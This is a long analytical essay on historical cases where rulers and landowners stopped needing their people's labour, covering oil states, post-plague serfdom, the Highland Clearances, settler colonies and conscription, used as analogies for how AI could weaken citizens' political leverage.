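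In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800. They first tracked each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals over time. In eight of them, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo then analysed 163 countries with fixed effects and found that, if anything, more oil income went with more democracy. They concluded that there was no "resource curse", the claimed tendency of natural resources to harm growth, government or democracy.

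Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected to the conclusion on two grounds. One was that the country histories had no comparison group. In an invented example, an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 35 while that of a similar country without oil rises from 20 to 60. Anyone who looked only at the oil state would conclude that oil had done no harm. In the real data, both groups of countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but those without oil went further and faster.

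The other objection was that Haber and Menaldo's model assumed oil had the same effect in every year since 1800, although governments controlled the oil money for only a few decades of that period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until about 1970, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in the developing world. Then governments there nationalized their oil industries or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

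Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. Raising the threshold for counting as an oil producer from $100 to $500 per person widens the gap to about five to one. Andersen and Ross also reran Haber and Menaldo's fixed-effects model but let the effect of oil change at a chosen date. For every date they tried from 1982 to 1990, oil had a statistically significant negative effect on democracy after that date.

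The size of the effect is less certain. In a related model, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person in 1980 lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point on a 100-point scale over five years. The same increase in 1984 lowers it by 4.7 points. Oil accounts for only about 3% of the changes over time in how democratic the oil producers were after 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because the model averages autocracies together with democracies, and other studies find that oil has no average effect on democracies.

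Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalization caused the change. Much of Latin America became democratic in the 1980s, and eastern Europe soon followed, while the largest oil producers were mostly in the Middle East. The model allows for regional trends, but geography may still explain some of the gap between the two groups.

Later work has mostly supported Andersen and Ross on the narrower question without settling the wider one. Autocracies often publish incomplete data, so dropping every incomplete case skews a sample towards democracies. The political scientist Ranjit Lall filled in the missing values statistically and also found a negative effect of oil, but only after the nationalizations. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that oil goes with less democracy worldwide, though the relationship varied considerably between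 regions and kinds of institution. In Latin America it may even be reversed. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that oil-rich countries there have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, suggest that the field may be further from agreement than it was a decade earlier.

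Guyana, where ExxonMobil found huge offshore oil deposits in 2015, shows how hard it is to tell whether oil is to blame in a single case. Its democracy has weakened during the boom, but Swenson and Schmoll think the idea of a resource curse can lead people to blame oil for political tensions that are much older (*Ballots over Barrels*).

There is reasonably good evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power once they control the income from it, but much less evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies.

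### Windfalls in Brazilian towns

Towns in one country share a constitution and a national history, so comparing them avoids some of the problems of comparing Norway with Nigeria. In Brazil, federal payments to a town jump when its population passes certain thresholds. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, compared towns just above a threshold with towns just below it, which should be alike in most respects except the money. They found that the towns that received more had more corruption, and that their mayors faced less educated challengers.

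Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied actual oil revenue in Brazil, which divides offshore royalties among its municipalities in a way that is close to random. Where institutions were weak, the royalties made incumbents more likely to win re-election. The researchers attribute this to politicians using the money to reward their supporters, and they expected no such effect where institutions were strong.

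*Do Natural Resources Influence Who Comes to Power and How?* also links rising oil prices in Colombia to less competitive elections and to more victories for legislators who favoured paramilitary groups.

These studies suggest that a vote can lose some of its force when a government has other sources of money. Everyone in these places could still vote, and each ballot counted as much as before, but in some of them incumbents had become harder to remove. In Paler's experiment in Indonesia, people watched the district's spending less closely when the money came from a windfall than when it came from their taxes, which may be one reason. A mayor with a windfall still has to face federal auditors and judges whom the town does not pay, but a national government with a windfall may control both.

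### Why some rulers share the money

Some theories of the rentier state predict that a ruler will spend oil money on schools and hospitals to keep people content. Others predict that the ruler will keep the money, since healthy and educated people would add little to the government's income and might cause trouble. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) begins with Oman, which seems to fit the first prediction, and Equatorial Guinea, which seems to fit the second. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades, Sultan Qaboos in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea.

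| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly resource rents per person, 1995–2014 | about $8,000 | about $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

By 2010 a child in Equatorial Guinea was about twelve times as likely to die as a child in Oman. President Obiang's small circle kept the oil money, and the state hardly existed outside the security services. The comparison is imperfect, because Equatorial Guinea started from a worse position and became a large oil producer only in the 1990s, a generation after Oman.

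Oman's own history is a better test, because the country had oil for several years under a ruler who shared almost none of it. Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, dreaded debt and repeatedly delayed the few schools and clinics he had agreed to build. In 1968 he allotted 75% of the budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

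A rebellion had begun in 1965 in Dhofar, in the south, where people resented their poverty more because the neighbouring Gulf states were growing rich. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and set out to take the whole country. A second movement appeared in the north the following year and began to attack towns. British officials doubted that Said could last beyond 1971. In July 1970 Qaboos removed him with British backing.

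Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Government spending rose from 20.6 million to 46 million rials by 1971. Oil income was growing so quickly that this was still only 92% of revenue. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept increasing the military budget, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels.

Eibl and Hertog argue that the danger of revolution gave Qaboos a reason to spend on his people, and that oil let him do it without taxing the rich or cutting the army. British diplomatic records support this argument. Qaboos told officials in private that Oman's stability depended on rapid development, and the diplomats had no obvious motive to flatter him in confidential reports. But Oman may not be typical, because the diplomats had a great deal of influence over Qaboos and his quarrel with his father was partly a family matter.

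Eibl and Hertog therefore looked for the same pattern around the world. They identified countries where a mass movement seriously threatened the regime and compared each with a weighted average of unthreatened countries that had followed a similar path until then. In oil states where the movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than it would otherwise have been. Access to health care and education also became more equal. They found no consistent improvement where the movement wanted to secede, presumably because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own state. They also found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, where governments had less to spend.

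The result held for left-wing movements but not for the few religious or far-right ones in the data. It also did not hold for rulers who relied on income from other minerals or foreign aid. That may be because those sums were much smaller, but it is still a reason for caution in applying the finding to money from AI.

Oman is evidence against Drago and Laine's objection that concessions won by the threat of revolt do not last. Its revolutionary movements had almost vanished by the late 1970s, yet its public services remained generous for decades. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last once they exist, partly because trying to abolish them would give opponents a cause to rally around. That would deter only a ruler who still has some reason to fear opponents.

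Omanis gained a great deal of welfare but little influence, and Qaboos remained an absolute ruler until he died in 2020. In the countries Eibl and Hertog studied, physical repression increased after a threat appeared, including in the oil states that also built schools.

### Norway and Kuwait

When oil companies made their first big discovery in Norway in 1969, the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest courts and a capable civil service. It now puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Successive governments have broadly followed a rule of spending only the fund's expected return, which they estimate at about 3% a year. Voters still remove governments, and the country is rich, equal and well run.

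Norway's experience fits the statistics, which show little effect of oil on rich countries or established democracies. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, call the research on democracies ambiguous, with several studies finding that oil makes democratic governments more stable. A country does not have to be rich to resist the curse. Timor-Leste was very poor when it became independent in 2002 and has lived mainly on oil and gas, yet its voters have changed the government several times.

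Norway has kept its democratic character through an enormous oil windfall, which makes it the best example among the oil states for anyone who believes that rights and elections can hold up on their own. But its government never stopped needing Norwegians, since most of them work and ordinary taxes still pay for most public spending. Norway's experience therefore doesn't show that a democracy would last if it no longer needed its people's work and taxes.

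Kuwait is a closer test because its government has hardly taxed its citizens for generations. Before oil, its rulers depended on merchants who could leave. When several leading pearl merchants sailed to Bahrain in 1910 to protest new taxes, the ruler dropped the taxes to get them back. Oil ended that dependence. Even so, the constitution of 1962 created an elected National Assembly that could question ministers and force them out, and in 2006 the assembly voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule. No other Gulf monarchy has had a parliament with comparable power.

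A state can have a strong parliament without needing its citizens' taxes. Kuwait's rulers may have wanted popular support for reasons other than revenue. Iraq claimed all of Kuwait when Kuwait became independent in 1961, and Kuwait adopted its constitution within eighteen months. Emirs closed the assembly in 1976 and again in 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the ruling family met leading Kuwaitis in exile and promised to restore the constitution, and Kuwait held elections in 1992.

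In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved a newly elected assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, during which he can rule without a parliament. Charles I of England also tried to rule without one, but he ran short of money. The assembly had survived for long periods without a tax bargain to support it, but the emir has oil revenue and large foreign investments, so he had no financial reason to keep it.

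### Other people's work

Most people who live in Kuwait cannot vote, even when the country has an elected assembly. Foreigners make up roughly 70% of the population there and nearly 90% in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They build the towers, drive the taxis and nurse the sick, and the Gulf economies would quickly stop working if they all left.

Migrant workers in the Gulf nevertheless have very little leverage. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a worker's right to stay in the country has traditionally depended on one employer. The Gulf states have loosened the rules to different degrees, but a migrant who organizes a strike still risks deportation and is easy to replace, because employers can recruit from many poorer countries.

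The citizens' position may be more relevant to AI. In Qatar and Kuwait the state employs most of the citizens who work, often in jobs that it created mainly to give them an income. Foreigners could do many of these jobs for less. The economy therefore scarcely needs the citizens, yet they live very well. Rulers share the wealth partly because they fear revolt, and partly out of family ties, religious duty and a wish for respect, though these last three motives are hard to measure. Sharing is also cheap when a country has a few hundred thousand citizens and some of the largest gas reserves in the world.

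This is more encouraging than Equatorial Guinea, but citizens have little say in the decisions that keep them comfortable. Their comfort also depends on keeping their citizenship, and Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of theirs since 2024.

### How far AI resembles oil

Comparing AI to oil understates the danger mainly because AI can do many of the things that oil money can only pay people to do. An oil-rich ruler who wants a larger police force has to hire police officers, who may refuse to act against a crowd that includes their relatives. He also needs people to run the wells. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, they stopped most of the country's exports and helped to bring down the shah. Some oil states reduce the risk by recruiting foreigners, as Bahrain does for its police, but foreigners can refuse orders too. Oil mainly frees a ruler from depending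 on taxpayers, so he still needs the support of officials, police and workers. AI could make it easier to replace all three groups together.

Oil states also need foreign customers. Other governments can refuse to buy the oil, as they did with Iraq's in the 1990s, and this gives outsiders leverage even when citizens have little. A country with enough AI and robots could make what its rulers want without selling anything abroad. It would probably still need imported chips for a long time, because very few places can make the most advanced ones. That dependence might restrain its government, but it would give power to foreign suppliers, not to the country's own people.

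Oil prices also collapse and fields eventually run dry, so a sensible ruler may educate people to earn a living once the oil income ends. AI would not run out in this way, though the income from it might. An oil field gives its owner rent because nobody else can copy it. Competitors can build AI models of similar quality, and if enough do, prices will fall and most of the benefit will go to customers.

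Competition of that kind would prevent a rentier state but would not protect anyone's job. Cheap AI from many suppliers could replace workers as thoroughly as expensive AI from one, and the government would then lose income tax without gaining a windfall. The comparison with oil combines the ruler's new income with the people's lost usefulness, but with AI either could happen without the other.

The comparison overstates the danger in other respects. Oil made its greatest political difference in autocracies and poor countries, while the largest AI companies are in the United States, a rich country with long-established elections. Ross's estimates imply little harm there. AI companies also sell much of their output to businesses that sell to ordinary households. An oil company can prosper while the people near its wells have no money, but a firm that sells AI to supermarkets and banks loses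 money if their customers become poor. This dependence would protect people only as long as households did most of the buying.

AI may also raise wages for a time, even as workers receive a smaller share of national income. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced workers' share. They estimate that some further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. An oil boom, by contrast, needs few local workers. But in their model, once labour's share falls past a certain point, any further fall lowers wages, and wages reach zero if the share does. Autor and Kausik warn that if workers do not own much of the capital, the politics could come to resemble those of mineral-rich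 states, with Norway as the hopeful exception.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little to keep autocrats in power while private foreign companies owned it, and began to help them when governments took the profits. At present private companies receive most of the income from AI. The usual remedies are for government to tax that income heavily or own the industry. Either could provide for everybody, but would also give the government the kind of revenue that helped oil autocrats survive. An established democracy might handle this revenue as Norway did. It would be more likely to succeed if it limited ministers' access to the money or paid some of it directly to residents, as Alaska does with its oil fund, but an autocracy would not need to do either.

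In such a country, citizens' remaining leverage is the threat of revolt, which may be the hardest part of Oman's experience to repeat. Said lost his throne because people close to him, including his son and the British, concluded that he could not hold on. They would have had much less reason to think so if he had owned the surveillance and drones that Drago and Laine expect.

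## Landlords and settlers who wanted land without its people

Oil freed some rulers from depending on taxpayers, but they still needed police and workers. Some landowners have needed people even less, because their land became more profitable once its residents had gone. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands replaced tenants with sheep, and settlers in North America and Australia wanted farms without the people who already lived there. The opposite situation, in which landowners had plenty of land but too few people to work it, helps show what those people lost.

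### When workers were scarce

The Black Death killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351 but left the fields and buildings intact. In much of western Europe the survivors gained from the shortage of workers. Real wages stayed high for about 250 years, and serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's land and made them work for him, gradually disappeared. Landlords in eastern Europe were also short of workers, but they made serfdom harsher.

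*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) offers an explanation for the eastern outcome. If a peasant can grow ten sacks of grain on empty land, no landlord can hire him for less than ten. He would also grow only about ten on the landlord's fields, so the landlord would make nothing. The landlord can live off the estate only if somebody stops the peasants from leaving. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together in any pair, but never all three at once.

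Russia spent about half the years between 1492 and 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden. It could not raise enough tax to pay its soldiers, so it gave many of them estates. Peasants then began leaving for better land along the Volga, which Russia started to conquer in 1552. A soldier whose peasants had left could not equip himself. The peasants had been free in 1550, but the state needed their work so badly that it gradually took away their right to move, and a century later they were serfs.

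Domar also asks when an owner would gain by freeing the people he holds. Free workers may produce more, but they cost more too, so he gains only if

*extra output from a free worker > extra cost of a free worker*.

In an invented example, a free worker produces 12 and an enslaved one 8, and the enslaved worker's food and shelter cost 3. If the free wage is 9, freeing the worker raises output by 4 but raises labour costs by 6, so the owner refuses. If population growth pushes the wage down to 4, labour costs rise by only 1, and the owner agrees. In a crowded country, Domar writes, the enslaved "become free provided they stay poor." This kind of freedom comes from labour having become cheap, and it gives workers no leverage. AI that made labour abundant might likewise remove the reason to force people to work while leaving them very little bargaining power.

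Domar admits that his model fails for England, where serfdom did not return after the plague. He suspects that the landlords could not unite because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other landlords' peasants to be free to move, and those who had lost few did not. His model takes politics as given, whereas Brenner's 1976 essay *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* makes politics central to the explanation. Brenner argues that western peasants had strong village communities that could resist their lords together, while eastern peasants were less organized. The historian Heide Wunder disputes this for Germany in *Peasant Organization and Class Conflict in Eastern and Western Germany*, arguing that eastern villages had communal institutions too.

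Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show how the same shortage could have opposite results. In their model, an employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", which stand for guards, friendly courts and anything else that makes it costly for a worker to refuse. A shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce, which makes force more worthwhile. It also improves what workers could get elsewhere, which makes force less worthwhile. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger. In invented numbers:

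| | Value of a worker's output | What the worker could get elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| After it, near growing towns | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| After it, with few towns and high grain prices | 14 | 7 | 7 |

The second row resembles western Europe, where a runaway serf could find work in a town. The third resembles eastern Europe, which had fewer and weaker towns and sold grain to western buyers. The model also implies that a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because that employer gains more by using force. Coerced workers benefit from skills they could use elsewhere, but may be worse off for having skills that only their present master values.

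The best statistical test is Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?*, which uses data on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. They found that landlords used more coercion, on balance, where workers were scarcer relative to land. This supports Domar, although it shows how much landlords coerced people who were already serfs, not why those people had become serfs.

### The plague and German politics

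Some of the gains that western peasants made may have lasted for centuries. Gingerich and Vogler (2021), in *Pandemics and Political Development*, argue that the severity of the outbreak mattered. Landlords could keep wages down by agreeing not to hire one another's peasants. Such an agreement could survive a mild outbreak, but after a severe one a landlord might save his harvest by breaking it, so landlords began to compete for workers and serfdom weakened. Peasants who could move then acquired land and took part in local elections, and their descendants became less willing to vote as a landlord told them.

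Gingerich and Vogler scored places in German-speaking Europe by how many outbreaks occurred nearby and how deadly they were, then compared places one standard deviation apart, a typical difference in exposure. In 1871 the Conservative Party, which defended the landed elite, had a vote share 11 to 14 percentage points lower in the harder-hit places. Those places also had more equal landholding. In July 1932 their vote for the Nazis was 3 to 9 points lower. Towns nearer the worst outbreaks were more likely to introduce elections between 1300 and 1500, though this result becomes less certain when the researchers add controls, which leave only 86 towns in the sample.

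The plague's effects are hard to separate from those of everything else that varied between the Rhine and Prussia. The plague was mildest in the north-east, which differed from the rest of Germany in other ways too, and a measure of exposure based on nearby outbreaks changes gradually across the map. The results hold in many checks, including comparisons within borders that predate the plague. But exposure alone explains only about 3% of the variation in the Nazi vote in 1930, compared with 21% for the Conservative vote in 1871.

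Dittmar and Bosshart, in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, find that eastern and western German cities had developed similarly before the plague. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to the west, and local self-government advanced only in the west. They attribute the split to political differences that existed before the plague. If they are right, western townspeople could take advantage of the scarcity of workers because rulers there were already competing for power.

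### The Highland Clearances

A Highland chief in the early eighteenth century measured his power partly by how many men he could bring to a fight. He let land cheaply to relatives and allies, who sublet it to small tenants and led them in war. Tenants had few legal rights to their farms, but a chief who evicted them weakened his army. Some landlords already cared more about rent. The Duke of Argyll, for example, was letting farms to the highest bidder before 1740.

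In April 1746 the British army defeated a largely Highland rebel force at Culloden. Parliament then disarmed the clans, abolished the chiefs' private courts and ended landholding in return for military service. A chief could no longer use a private army, and he increasingly needed money to live like other British aristocrats. His tenants kept some military value, because the government wanted Highland regiments for its wars against France and in America. Landlords who raised recruits gained money and favour in London, and often promised land to the recruits' families. The demand for recruits shrank after Waterloo in 1815.

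Sheep farming spread north from the 1760s. One farmer from the Lowlands or northern England, with a few shepherds, could pay more for a glen than all the families who lived there together. In 1792 people in Ross-shire rounded up thousands of sheep and tried to drive them out of the county, but soldiers stopped the drive.

The largest clearances took place on the Sutherland estate in the far north between 1807 and 1821. The estate belonged to the Countess of Sutherland, whose husband was one of the richest men in Britain. Her managers moved thousands of people from the inland valleys to small plots on the coast and leased the valleys to sheep farmers. Karl Marx put the number moved at 15,000, but most later estimates are lower. In Strathnaver in 1814, men working for Patrick Sellar, a manager who was taking over the land for his own sheep farm, burned houses so that the tenants could not return.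 In 1816 a jury acquitted him of charges over several deaths.

The managers did not at first want all these people to leave. They made the coastal plots too small to live on so that the tenants would have to fish or work for wages. The county's population rose slightly, from about 23,000 in 1801 to nearly 24,000 in 1821. On the west coast and in the islands, landlords needed workers to gather and burn seaweed for kelp, an ash used to make soap and glass. Highland landlords supported an 1803 law whose stated purpose was to protect passengers, but which also kept the landlords' workers at home by making emigration much more expensive.

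Kelp sold for around £20 a ton at its wartime peak but less than £5 by about 1830. Landlords who had tried to prevent emigration began to pay for it. When potato blight arrived in 1846, many tenants could neither pay rent nor feed themselves. John Gordon of Cluny, who had bought South Uist, Benbecula and Barra, shipped nearly 3,000 people to Canada between 1848 and 1851. His agents forced some of them aboard, and many arrived destitute.

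Several things slowed the evictions. Landlords had to give notice and wait for leases to end, and crowds sometimes drove off the officers who brought the notices. Kelp and army recruitment gave some landlords a reason to keep people. A few also felt bound to their tenants. Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan, on Skye, fed thousands of people during the famine, but it ruined him, and he had to take an office job in London. Many old families sold their land in these decades, often to outsiders with no such ties. Some landlords looked after people they did not need, but doing so made it harder for them to keep their land.

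### Colonies that wanted workers and colonies that wanted land

European colonists faced a similar choice on a larger scale. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite earlier research showing that colonists were more likely to force native people to work where the population was dense. In Peru from the 1570s, Spain made Andean communities send a share of their men to the silver mines at Potosí. On Caribbean islands where most of the native population had died, planters brought in enslaved Africans.

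In settler colonies, the newcomers did much of the work themselves or brought in others to do it, so the original inhabitants were mainly an obstacle to getting land. The Cherokee in Georgia had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia and President Andrew Jackson did not act on the ruling. In 1838 the army removed about 16,000 Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 died. Cotton planters wanted the land and already had enslaved people to work it. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued from cases like this one that settler colonies tend to eliminate native societies because settlers want the land itself.

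The difference is clearest where colonists' needs changed. Britain cultivated Native nations in Canada as military allies until the War of 1812. Once the danger from the United States faded, Britain moved their affairs from military to civilian officials and began trying to turn them into settled farmers. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops in 1904 to kill or drive out the Herero. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had argued that the colony needed them as labourers. The German government withdrew the order after about two months, partly for economic reasons, but soldiers then put the survivors in labour camps, where a large share died.

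Being needed for their labor therefore gave people some protection against expulsion and extermination, but very little against cruelty. King Leopold II of Belgium depended on Congolese villagers to collect rubber, and his agents took hostages and killed people to force the villagers to work. The population fell drastically. Most of the deaths in Spanish America came from disease, which struck whether or not colonists wanted workers, so population losses alone are a misleading measure of how much being needed protected people.

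Northern Australia is a closer parallel to automation. Cattle stations there relied on Aboriginal stockmen, who lived on their ancestral land and received rations and low pay. In 1966 a tribunal ruled that they must receive equal wages from December 1968. Many station owners then dismissed them, used more fences and helicopters, and pushed their families off the land. But Aboriginal people won land rights just as the cattle industry was ceasing to need their labour. The Gurindji people had walked off Wave Hill station in 1966 and demanded their land back. They won wide support in the cities, and the government returned part of the land in 1975. A law passed the following year let other Aboriginal groups in the Northern Territory claim land, and Aboriginal people now own about half of the Territory.

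### Colonized peoples as a precedent for AI

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes the devastation of Indigenous societies under colonialism as the closest precedent for an extreme outcome of AGI. The comparison mainly concerns lost skills. Suppose an AI program improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85%. Fewer students then learn to program, so the same AI may beat 95% of the next generation without improving. Firms automate more work, and young people have fewer skilled adults to learn from, which weakens their skills further. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, sees a similar collapse in Indigenous communities that lost both their traditional work and the people who taught it.

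The comparison is weak on this point. Carvalho notes that colonial governments confiscated land and children and suppressed religious ceremonies, so we can't tell how much skill people would have lost through economic competition alone. He also gives a counterexample from the board game Go. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human players studied its moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

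Colonialism fits better with another of Carvalho's arguments, in which he contrasts the owners of advanced AI with feudal lords. A feudal lord could fight but could not grow his own food, so he depended on peasants. The owner of advanced AI and robots might not depend on anybody. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow its food and run its house. The family no longer needs employees or customers, and because it sells nothing, the state has no sales or wages to tax. He concludes that such an elite would have no incentive to support a basic income.

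Settlers who brought their own workers were in roughly this position towards the people whose land they wanted. But they usually belonged to a separate political community in which native people had no vote, whereas the owners of AI companies, at least in the United States, live under the same governments as most of the people their machines might replace. Settlers also wanted land that native people already held, while an AI company can replace an accountant without taking the accountant's property. The parallel would be much closer if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account of absolute disempowerment.

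### What helped people who were no longer needed

Jobs elsewhere probably helped displaced Highlanders most. Highland landlords didn't want their labour, but other employers did, so they could work on Lowland harvests, build railways or move to Glasgow. This protection depends on somebody else needing workers, so it would fail if AI could do the work more cheaply everywhere. It would last for a while if automation reached some industries or countries much later than others.

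Highlanders could also emigrate, partly because colonial governments wanted settlers. The Highland and Island Emigration Society helped nearly 5,000 people move to Australia in the 1850s, when employers there were short of shepherds. Some of the land that Highland emigrants farmed had recently belonged to Indigenous people. A country that needed no workers would have less reason to admit poor migrants, so emigration would remain open mainly to people with money or relatives abroad.

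People can receive poor relief even when nobody needs them, but its effects depend on who pays. England had required parishes to support their poor since 1601, while Scottish law gave unemployed people who were fit to work no right to relief. A reform of 1845 made Scottish parishes spend more on their poor. Landowners paid much of the cost, which gave them another reason to ship tenants abroad. During the famine, charities and the government fed people in Scotland, and far fewer died than in Ireland, though the Scottish crisis was also much smaller, affecting perhaps 200,000 people rather than millions. Relief could continue in an automated economy, and wealth from machines would make it more affordable, but the people paying for it should not be able to save money by getting rid of the recipients.

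Public opinion was slow to have an effect. In 1845 *The Times* reported on families from Glencalvie sheltering in a churchyard after their eviction, but the landlord did not take them back. By the 1880s crofters, the small tenants who remained, could apply more kinds of pressure. They refused to pay rent and occupied grazing land, and in 1884 the government sent marines to Skye. Parliament gave many crofters the vote the same year, and in 1885 Highland voters elected several MPs who supported their cause. The Crofters Act of 1886 let tenants keep their land as long as they paid the rent, pass it on to their heirs, and ask a commission to set a fair rent.

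The rent strike worked partly because landlords wanted the rent, and people with no income from work might have none to withhold. The votes, the newspapers and the cost of sending marines did not depend on anyone wanting to employ a crofter, and neither did a crofter's right to the land once the act had passed. But the act did little for cottars, the poorest Highlanders, who had no land and so no tenancy for it to protect.

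## Soldiers and police: armies that need recruits and orders that can be refused

A Highland chief had a reason to keep his tenants as long as he needed them to fight. National governments have needed far more soldiers, and a state that wants millions of willing recruits may offer them rights in return. Governments also use soldiers and police to keep control at home, where people have power because they can refuse orders. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd may fall if the troops refuse. The need for recruits matters mainly in large wars, but refusal can determine whether a government survives even if it has a small army and no foreign enemies. Automation could reduce the need for recruits without weakening the power to refuse, or the reverse.

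### Rights in return for service

In the 1950s the sociologist Stanislav Andreski tried to explain inequality by who does the fighting. According to *Stanislav Andreski*, Liberty and Power's summary of his work, he thought all power ultimately rests on the ability to compel people by violence, so he expected those who hold arms to rank highest. His "military participation ratio" is the share of a population that the state uses for war. A society that relies on a few armoured horsemen has a low ratio and tends to be very unequal, while one that arms most of its men tends to be more equal. Andreski also considered how easily the people at the top could suppress everyone else, and whether soldiers owned their weapons or got them from the state.

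*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares European rulers to gangsters running a protection racket. Rulers fought one another and took money and men from their subjects to do it. When people resisted, rulers had to grant them some protection and accept some limits on their own power. Resistance could be considerable, as in southern France, where almost every district listed at least 30% of its conscripts as missing between 1798 and 1805.

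Even a conscript who turns up may not fight hard. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) models this problem. A governing elite needs ordinary people to risk their lives for the country, so it offers them a share of its wealth if they fight well. Once peace looks secure, however, the elite gains by breaking its promise, so soldiers have reason to doubt it, just as lenders had reason to doubt the Stuart kings. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that the elite can sometimes solve this problem by giving people the vote, because voters can then take their share themselves.

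A simplified example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose paying the soldiers would cost the elite 10, and giving them the vote would cost 30 because the new voters would tax the rich. In settled times, the chance of another war is 10%. If the elite stops paying, it saves 10, but the people will not fight next time. If the elite would lose 60 in a defeat, its expected loss is only 6, so it would stop paying. Soldiers who foresee this will not fight for the promise of pay.

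The elite has to grant the vote only once, just after the war, when another war is still likely. If the chance of another war is then 60%, an elite that breaks its promise saves 30 but loses 36 on average, so it keeps the promise.

| Elite's loss if defeated | Would it keep paying in settled times? | Would it grant the vote after the war? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No (saves 10, risks 2) | No (saves 30, risks 12) | No concession |
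| 60 | No (saves 10, risks 6) | Yes (saves 30, risks 36) | The vote |
| 150 | Yes (saves 10, risks 15) | It has no need to | Payment without the vote |

Democracy is therefore most likely when the danger is moderate. When the danger is very great, soldiers can trust the elite to go on paying them, so the elite can keep its political power. Ticchi and Vindigni use their theory to explain why Germany built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and the United States gradually extended the vote. The model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back later.

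The argument applies only to mass armies. Ticchi and Vindigni cite the historian Brian Downing, who argues that early modern wars destroyed representative assemblies across much of Europe. Professional soldiers fought those wars, so rulers needed people's money more than their willingness to fight.

Even mass service does not always earn a reward. The Israeli sociologist Yagil Levy uses the term "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn military service into rights. This ability varied greatly among the French army's recruits from West Africa. By the First World War, men from four coastal towns in Senegal could already elect a member of the French parliament. Their deputy, Blaise Diagne, secured a law in 1916 that confirmed both their French citizenship and their duty to serve. France also conscripted many villagers from the interior, who had no deputy in Paris, and most of them remained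 subjects without the vote.

### How often conscripts gained the vote

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether men gained the vote in exchange for military service, using data from 1817 to about 2000. They included only countries where some men still lacked the vote, which left 1,371 observations, each covering one country in one year. In that sample, governments extended the vote to men of another social class 47 times.

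Without conscription, a country had about a 1.5% chance of extending the vote in any given year, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. If those yearly chances stayed the same throughout a four-year war, a country with conscription would have about a 40% chance of extending the vote during the war, compared with 6% for a country without it.

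The researchers also tried to rule out the possibility that governments gave in because they feared armed men. If fear were the main reason, conscription should also have led to other democratic reforms, especially just after a war, when the soldiers came home. They found no sign of this. They also found that conscription didn't make governments more likely to extend the vote to women alone. This fits the idea that the vote was a reward for service, since hardly any state conscripted women. Some women did benefit from wider wartime reforms. Canada gave the vote to military nurses in 1917, and Britain gave it to many women over 30 in 1918, partly because of their work during the war.

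This is fairly good evidence for a narrow claim. The effect remains when each country is compared only with itself over time, but 47 extensions is a small sample, and large wars change much besides recruitment. The vote did not necessarily let soldiers choose their government. German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but the emperor still appointed the chancellor.

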